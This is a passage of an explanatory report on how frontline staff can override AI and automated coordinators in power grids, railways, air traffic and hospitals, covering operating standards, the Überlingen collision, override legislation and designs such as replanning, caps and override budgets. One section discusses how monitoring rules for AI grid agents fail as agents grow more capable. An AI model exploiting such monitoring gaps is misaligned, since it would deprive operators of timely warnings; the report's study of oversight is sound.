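where *d*′ measures how well the person can tell bad work from good, *F* is the share of good work they wrongly reject, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The staff who caught 21.5% of errors had a *d*′ of about 0.86 and rejected 5% of good work. If they rejected 20% instead, they would catch 50.6% of errors with no more skill. This is a reasonable bargain for a signaller who can hold a train for a minute while checking a report. It is a bad one for a department that diverts ambulances, where each false alarm sends patients to another crowded hospital.

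## What do laws and operating rules let frontline staff do?

A signaller who lets a bad plan run to avoid a difficult call from a manager might intervene if a rule protected that decision. Power grids and railways have such rules, most of them older than AI coordinators, and they mainly protect staff who refuse to carry out an instruction. In health care, a bill before the US Senate would also protect staff who substitute their own decision.

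### Grid instructions in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the operating standards for the continent's grids. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), a power station or local distribution company must follow instructions from the organisations that run the high-voltage network or balance supply and demand, unless it physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) applies the same rule to instructions from reliability coordinators, who oversee a wider area.

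Both standards came out of a revision that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in *Order No. 817* (2015). The current version of TOP-001 took effect on 1 April 2024, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces the standards. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) includes neither TOP-001 nor IRO-001 in its list of standards that took effect two years later.

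Suppose a grid operator tells a gas plant to raise its output by 100 MW, but the plant's engineer knows that the turbine can safely add only 60. The engineer can refuse. An engineer who only thinks that another plant would be a better choice has to comply, because raising the output wouldn't violate any requirement. The exceptions excuse the recipient from carrying out a particular instruction, but don't authorize them to do something else instead.

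After refusing, the plant must tell the grid operator that it can't comply. The operator has its own duty to keep the area reliable, by acting itself or instructing others. In this example it could replan by phone, ordering 60 MW from the plant and finding the other 40 MW elsewhere.

The plant must also be able to produce a copy of the requirement that justified its refusal. This discourages excuses, but staff can refuse because of something they know locally only if an existing rule covers it. Before the European blackout of 2006, the best reason to refuse was that nobody had properly checked the new time for switching off the line. Under the American standard, an engineer with that objection would need to point to a rule requiring the check.

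Recipients may also not know why they received an instruction. In comments published by NERC (2014), Daniel Duff of Liberty Electric Power described a generating unit that the grid operator no longer needs. If the reason is cost, the owner may decide to keep the unit running, but if the reason is a network problem the owner can't see, doing so could be a violation. Duff wanted operators to say which kind of instruction they were giving. Regulators were more worried about people treating instructions as optional. NERC's draft *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2014) quotes their view that directives should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies".

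These standards assume a person gives the order. The industry's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so it is unclear how the duty to obey and the right to refuse would apply if an AI system sent commands directly to power stations.

### Challenging an order on the railway

Under section 218.97 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2016), rail workers can refuse an order if they believe in good faith that it breaks a rule on handling rail vehicles, track switches or derails (devices that deliberately derail a runaway vehicle before it reaches another track). They don't have to prove the violation first. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) updated penalty wording and web addresses elsewhere in this part of the code but did not change section 218.97.

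If a supervisor tells a yard worker to push wagons along a track that the worker doesn't think is clear, the worker must report the concern, and the railroad can't make the worker carry out the order until the worker and supervisor have resolved the challenge. The supervisor can withdraw the order, the worker can accept it, or they can agree on a compromise. If they can't agree, another manager who doesn't work for the supervisor must review the dispute immediately. Railroads with fewer than 400,000 staff hours a year (about 200 full-time workers) don't have to provide this immediate review.

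The manager may decide that the order is lawful and tell the worker to carry it out, but must then explain that federal law may protect a worker who still refuses in good faith. The worker can also file a written protest before the end of the shift and ask for a further review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022), workers can sue railroads that punish them for refusing to violate federal safety rules.

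In the meantime, the railroad can give the job to somebody else, provided it tells that person about the challenge and they don't also object in good faith. A supervisor therefore can't get round a refusal by giving the job to a colleague who hasn't noticed the danger, without telling them about the challenge.

This procedure suits a yard because wagons can usually stand still while a dispute is settled. A separate rule for track workers, quoted by their union, BMWE, lets them stay clear of the track until the railroad resolves their challenge. Neither rule helps a dispatcher who thinks a computed plan sends the wrong train first, because running trains in a poor order doesn't violate a safety rule.

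### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In aviation, pilots must follow their airliner's onboard collision-avoidance system over both the controller's instructions and their own judgement. The system runs conventional software and exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

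On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning that should have alerted him. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's pilots kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend because he didn't know what the aircraft systems had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

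The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level. It became dangerous because the Boeing's system had selected a descent that depended on the Tupolev climbing. Mixing the two plans was worse than following either one, as it is when one dispatcher in the two-site model follows a new plan and the other keeps to the old one.

German investigators found that the international rules on using collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near miss between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system, was an earlier warning. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's advice even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger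 the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to that advice. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre made on the system's advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

The rule requires pilots to refuse the controller's instruction but doesn't let them choose their own escape manoeuvre. The equipment deserves priority because it has fresher information than the controller, needs only seconds to act and coordinates both aircraft. These reasons don't support local human judgement in general. For example, a signaller who sends a held train early hasn't coordinated with anyone at the next junction.

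Part of the Überlingen problem began before the emergency, when the controller lost a warning tool to maintenance. The American grid standard gives frontline staff unusual power over such maintenance. Grid organisations must give control room operators the authority to approve planned maintenance of their own monitoring and control equipment, so an operator can refuse work that would disable an alarm on a difficult night.

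### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, would give health workers much broader protection. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025. It covers licensed, registered or certified professionals, including home health aides, as well as people who decide on coverage for health insurers. It might have protected the naviHealth case managers who reportedly faced dismissal for straying from a prediction, if their work counted as deciding coverage.

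Employers would have to let these professionals override an AI system's output promptly when they judged this "appropriate for the patient" or necessary to comply with the law. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output, which is broad enough to include substitution. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers to review the employer's use of AI.

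The bill also tries to protect staff who use this right. An employer couldn't dismiss, discipline or poorly review someone for an override that met the bill's conditions. Fines would go up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for a repeat, and workers could sue. Employers couldn't share data on how often an identifiable person departed from the system's advice, except in limited cases such as malpractice proceedings, though they could still study how well the system performed. The limit on sharing should make staff less afraid of override logs, but it could also make it harder for a hospital to learn whose overrides help patients. In the bail study, the quality of overrides differed greatly between judges, even though the judges overrode about equally often.

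It is less clear whether the bill covers scheduling tools. It applies to technology that supports decisions by producing an output, such as a prediction or recommendation, using algorithms or models that are based on clinical guidelines or "derive relationships from training data". Read literally, this includes a machine-learning program that recommends which patient should get a bed. A conventional optimiser that assigns the same bed by fixed rules might not be covered, unless those rules came from clinical guidelines. The nurse's legal protection would then depend on how the software was built, even though her override would have the same effect on other patients. The bill's name for these systems includes the phrase "clinical decision support", which also suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly about treatment. Regulations could settle the point if the bill became law.

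The *Right to Override Act* looks unlikely to become law for now. LegiScan's page on the bill (2025) lists no action since the Senate referred it to its health committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The argument over unreviewed overrides

Supporters argue that formal responsibility without a usable override puts patients at risk. MeriTalk reports that Markey, at the hearing where he introduced the bill, described nurses who needed a supervisor "three floors away" to approve an override. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) lists endorsements from three unions, including National Nurses United, whose president said nurses' clinical expertise "cannot and should not be automated".

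Hospitals opposed a similar California bill, AB 2575. A coalition letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), argued that the bill would let workers override potentially life-saving advice without review or supervision, and that hospitals would risk being sued if they tried to correct a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

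The federal bill partly answers this objection, since patients could still sue for malpractice or negligence over an override, but a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt. Because the bill relies on the professional's own judgement at the time, an employer could have trouble disciplining someone whose overrides were sincere but repeatedly wrong, though it could probably still require more training.

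California has strengthened clinicians' formal authority but rejected specific protection for those who use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. On 30 September 2026, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have added the protection. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, explains that he objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards.

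### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

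These duties support stops, refusals and substitutions, but not full takeover, because Article 14 does not require staff to be able to run a network without the system. The organisation also chooses who oversees the system, so a railway or grid company could give the authority to a supervisor rather than to the person nearest the operation.

Much of the software that coordinates networks may fall outside these duties. The Act's entry for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It omits rail and air traffic, where separate EU laws govern the safety of equipment. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to products under those laws.

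An AI system on a power grid counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act only if it is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An AI tool that warns of overloaded lines might qualify, while one that only picks the cheapest power stations probably wouldn't. In health care, the high-risk list includes emergency triage and ambulance dispatch but not ordinary bed allocation. The list also omits trading programs, though the EU's kill switch rules already cover trading firms.

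The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, staff who want to override a system have to rely on other laws, their contracts and their employer's rules.

### Who counts the harm to others?

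| Rule | What justifies the override | Who deals with effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid standards | The instruction is impossible or would break a requirement | The grid operator, once the recipient has reported the problem |
| US rail challenge | The worker believes in good faith that the order breaks a safety rule | Railroad managers, while the job waits |
| Aviation collision avoidance | The system tells the pilot to climb or descend | The systems on both aircraft, then the controller |
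| Right to Override Act | The professional judges it appropriate for the patient | The bill assigns this to nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system decides to intervene | The Act leaves this to suppliers and users of the system |

None of these rules requires a frontline worker to add up the gains and losses across a network. The grid, rail and aviation rules don't need that calculation because they limit what the worker may do and leave another person or system to coordinate what follows. A refusal still has drawbacks. The power has to come from another plant, and the wagons may block a track while managers review the challenge.

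The Senate bill's combination of a broad power and a narrow test is reasonable for a clinical override. But if the bill covers bed programs, a nurse who took a bed meant for someone on another ward would pass the test, because the bed was appropriate for her own patient. The other patient might never learn why the wait was longer, so the right to sue would be of little use.

Requiring the nurse to prove that her override was best for the whole hospital would be no better, since she can't see the other wards. Congress could instead protect substitution when a clinician changes one patient's treatment, and follow the grid standards when beds or staff are scarce. The nurse could then refuse a patient her ward couldn't safely care for, and would have to report the reason, but someone who could see the whole hospital would decide where the patient went.

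## How can an override be designed to do less damage?

A nurse can refuse a patient but leave the search for another bed to a supervisor who can see the other wards. The nurse supplies the local fact, and the supervisor decides what to do about it. Designers can build a similar split into planning software. They can also limit the damage an override does when staff have no time to refer the decision to someone else.

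### Enter a fact, then replan

In the safest design, a worker enters a fact or a limit, such as "platform 4 is full" or "no more than 1,000 MW on this line", and the coordinator computes a new plan for every site. NESO's engineers can do this by setting a flow limit and leaving the choice of power stations to the optimiser. This design prevents the failure in the two-site model, where site 2 kept following a plan that site 1 had abandoned.

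TenneT's GridOptions tool gives advice but can't yet take this kind of input. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes an interface that would. After a sudden line failure, the operator would choose a region to study and give the AI less than five minutes to find plans that could withstand a second failure. With several hours to spare, the operator could lock the switch settings at one substation, have the AI recompute the rest, then lock the settings at a second substation and repeat.

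Holding one part of the plan fixed is a substitution, but recomputing the rest removes much of the harm. In the two-site example, the joint loss was 8 when site 1 alone switched fully to 2. If the coordinator accepts the 2 and moves site 2 to its best response of 4/3, the loss is 16/9 + 8/9, or about 2.67. If the coordinator chooses both actions, the loss falls to 1.6, so staff should enter the fact rather than their own solution whenever they can.

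Replanning takes time, because someone has to enter the fact, wait for the new plan and read it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines a "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, so the operator has eight minutes to decide. If the AI takes five minutes to replan, three remain for entering the limit and checking the result. If the power station needed 16 minutes, the operator would have only four minutes, too few for the AI to replan, and would have to choose an existing plan.

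### See the effect before confirming

When staff choose their own action, software can calculate its effect on other sites before they confirm it. This would catch mistakes like the switching error at Landesbergen. Some AI systems already check their own changes this way. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which tests its repairs in an isolated environment, has a second AI agent check them, and can undo them before accepting a fix. A control room could test an operator's change the same way. GridOptions doesn't offer such a test either. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

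A preview takes time to run and read, so it should never delay a stop. The preview also depends on the coordinator's data. If those data don't include the crowd on the platform, a preview of releasing the held train will show the delay to the express and no benefit, and a single overall score would discourage a good override. The screen should instead show the effects on other sites separately, so that the worker can weigh them against the facts the software lacks.

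### Limit the size and set an end time

Software can enforce a cap on the size of a change with almost no delay. The cap's main use is to limit the damage from large mistakes. Suppose the worker at site 1 may move at most 1 away from the plan. A worker who wanted to switch to 2 has to stop at 1, and the joint loss is 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the loss from either switching fully or obeying the plan. If the worker misread the situation and the original plan was right, the cap reduces the loss from 12 to 3.

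The right cap depends on how tightly the sites are linked. With δ = 10, even a change of 1 produces a loss of 21, so a busy junction needs a much tighter cap than a rural branch line. A size cap doesn't work for all-or-nothing choices, such as which train goes first. Managers could instead limit how long those changes last, for example by letting a dispatcher reorder trains only for the next half-hour.

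An expiry time keeps an override from lasting longer than the problem that prompted it. A signaller who closes a crowded platform to trains at 17:05 may forget to reopen it once the crowd has gone, and the coordinator will keep planning around a problem that no longer exists. If the closure ends at 17:25 unless the signaller renews it, the coordinator can also plan ahead for the reopening. Each renewal takes only seconds, but twelve overrides that expire every 15 minutes produce 48 prompts an hour.

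The situation must also be safe when the override expires. If an engineer has switched off a line because a crew is working on it, a timer must not switch it back on. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that British trainee controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. By the same reasoning, a substitution can expire automatically if returning to the coordinator's plan is safe, but a safety stop should last until someone confirms that the danger has passed.

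An override can expire when conditions change instead of after a set time. In the design by Koster and colleagues, the AI keeps testing an accepted plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator when the plan becomes less effective.

### Record the reason

If staff record why they overrode the plan, developers can stop the coordinator from repeating the mistake. An override may last only a few seconds, and writing down the reason can take longer, so staff could choose a rough category at once and add the details when things are quieter. The record should also include what happened afterwards at other sites, which software could fill in.

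If the fact that prompted an override is missing from the coordinator's data, it is safer to add it and check whether the coordinator's plans improve than to train software simply to copy overrides. A program trained on the choices of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, for example, would learn their errors too.

The records can also help staff. Mussi and colleagues suggest "mirroring", in which an AI system shows people patterns in their own decisions. For example, a dispatcher might discover that they tend to favour long-distance trains.

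### A budget for overrides

Managers could also limit how many overrides each worker makes. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a worker should use a limited supply. The worker has *K* overrides for *T* periods, with one decision in each. The worker can see how much an override would gain now, but not how much one would gain later.

In one example, the standard rule gives a place in a housing programme to the needier of two households, and an override gives it to the household that would benefit more. If need and benefit are unrelated, the needier household is also the one that would benefit more half the time, and in those cases an override gains nothing.

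The worker should override when today's gain is at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *V* is the total benefit the worker can expect, *τ* is the number of periods left, including this one, and *k* is the number of overrides left. The difference is the value of keeping one more override for the future.

Suppose a worker has one override to use over two periods. If they save it, they will use it in the second period whenever it offers any gain. If half of cases offer no gain and the rest offer an average gain of 6, a saved override is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 on average. The worker should therefore use it in the first period only if the gain is above 3.

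How often that happens depends on how the gains vary. In all of these invented examples, helpful overrides gain 6 on average, so the threshold is 3.

| Gain when an override helps | Chance of using it in the first period | Expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 2, 6 or 10, equally likely | 33% | 4.67 |
| 1 in nine cases out of ten, 51 in the other | 5% | 5.4 |

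A worker who used the override at the first useful opportunity would gain 4.5 on average in every row. Waiting helps most in the last row, where most gains are too small to justify giving up a chance to gain 51.

High stakes alone are no reason to save overrides. If every gain were 100 times larger, the threshold for overriding would rise by the same factor, so the worker should override just as often. Saving overrides makes sense when a few cases matter far more than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues also calculated the best strategy for a worker with five overrides over 20 periods. When gains were occasionally very large, the worker concentrated overrides in the final periods, when there was less reason to keep waiting. When very large gains were unlikely, the worker used overrides at a nearly constant rate.

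### Caseworkers in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers had used their own judgement, not an algorithm, to place households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict the usual placement, and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

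The overrides varied with the supply of places. When more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the prediction. An increase of 4.4 exits (one standard deviation) was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in several later months.

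These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but could have other explanations. Households that wait over the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which could lead caseworkers to disagree with the usual rule more often. Some of the apparent overrides may also be errors in the decision tree. The researchers couldn't observe what each override gained, so they can't tell whether the overrides helped or whether a formal budget would have improved them.

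### Why a network needs more than a budget

The model has no term for spillovers. To include them, the worker would have to subtract the harm elsewhere from the local gain and compare the result with the threshold. In the two-period example, an override that gains 6 locally but causes a loss of 5 at another site has a net gain of 1. The worker should save the override for later, but would use it now if they saw only the local gain.

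A budget could make spillovers worse, because it limits the number of overrides but not their size. A worker with only one override will save it for the case where it seems to help most. In the two-site model, this is when local conditions differ most from the plan, which is also when a full switch does the most harm if δ = 1. The switch adds 4 to the joint loss when θ₁ is 2, but 16 when θ₁ is 4. A budget therefore works better alongside a cap on the size of each override or a preview of its effects elsewhere.

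The model also assumes that the gain in one period is independent of the gain in the next. On a railway, a faulty software update could produce dozens of bad instructions in an hour, and a signaller with five overrides a month would soon run out. In a quiet month, the signaller would have overrides left over. These become worthless at the end of the month, so the threshold for using one falls to zero and even a trivial local gain seems worth taking.

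The most serious danger of an override budget is that it could block a necessary stop. A signaller who has used every override must still be able to stop trains when someone is on the track. Stops and safety refusals should not count towards any budget. Managers could review them afterwards to check that staff haven't presented a preference about train order as a safety problem. Even for substitutions, a flexible limit would be better than a fixed one. For instance, a dispatcher's sixth substitution in a shift could require a colleague's agreement.

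### AI systems that call for help

Designers can also limit how often an AI system interrupts people. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid and could warn an operator when they had low confidence in their actions. No real operators took part. Each warning used one unit of an "attention budget", which held up to three units and recovered by 1.5 a day. To count, a warning had to come between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, so that a person would have had time to study the problem.

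The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. In the other three, it gave only about ten minutes' notice, which was too late to count. It sent an average of 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. Most weren't followed by a blackout, so an operator might have started to ignore them.

A more capable agent can also be harder to monitor. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that sent a warning when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when the agent tried to fix problems, because the rule used up the attention budget on overloads the agent could resolve. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised the totals to 21 and 13. AI agents have improved greatly since 2021, so they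 should fail less often, but their remaining failures may be harder to predict.

Bad data can also make a confidence score misleading. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a grid operator sees each recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for more information or look for another action. The researchers tested the AI by altering or removing some of the measurements it received, while leaving the simulated grid unchanged, and counting how often its recommendation changed. If one faulty meter can reverse the advice, the operator shouldn't rely much on the confidence score.

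*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard way for AI agents to hand over cases to people. An agent with weak or conflicting evidence would decline to act, and the system would record the reason and call a person. Frequent handovers could reveal missing data or badly chosen limits. An agent could also ask a short question, with a default answer if nobody replies in time. In a control room, that default would need to be chosen carefully, because a signaller who was too busy to reply could be recorded as having agreed.

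Handovers that the system requests help only when it can detect its own uncertainty. A system with no data about a crowded platform may assign high confidence to a bad plan. Staff therefore also need to be able to intervene without being asked.

### What researchers have tested so far

Much of this work on shared control comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. AIODP, an online catalogue of AI projects, lists it as running from October 2023 to March 2027. The project considers three arrangements. AI can advise while people act, people and AI can decide together, or AI can run the operation with people able to take back control if it fails.

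How people override an AI depends on how they share the work with it. On a highly automated railway, according to Mussi and colleagues, supervisors would adjust the system's priorities or delay thresholds. In air traffic control, AI would propose how to divide the airspace among controllers. It could wait for a supervisor's consent or, with more automation, act first and let the supervisor revise the result. Mussi and colleagues want people to act as "directors" who give AI agents instructions, because people who only monitor a system lose concentration and skill.

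These roles are still proposals, although researchers have built some of the tools. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official summary of the project's work from October 2024 to September 2025, reports "what-if" displays, methods for estimating an AI system's uncertainty and better simulators. It also describes a testing plan that includes 62 measures, 12 scenarios and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The summary gives no results on how well people override the systems.

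The evidence from real operators is limited. Koster and colleagues based their replanning interface on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud, but report no user test of the design. Viebahn and colleagues tested the existing advisory tool with operators, but did not test the operators' ability to reject poor advice.

Railways are also still developing these tools. At a Swedish event in May 2026, researchers and suppliers demonstrated AI tools for detecting conflicts between trains, according to Rail JU's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026). DB InfraGO's digital system, which will let dispatchers and signallers accept or reject advice, is due from 2027.

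In air traffic control, Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system automated controllers' decisions. Their own project, separate from AI4REALNET, tested two prototypes in simulated exercises from the basic course for British controllers. One followed rules written with experts, and the other used optimisation. Human instructors graded both. To check that the grading was consistent, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, including some by human trainees. The assessment leaves out communication skills and human factors, so it can't show whether a controller could take over from either program in time.

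None of these studies directly compares replanning with substitution. Researchers could do this in a simulator by giving operators the same fault and the same fact that the system lacks, then having half of them enter the fact and wait for a new plan while the other half change the plan by hand. They could then compare the results across the whole network, including the minutes the first group lost waiting.
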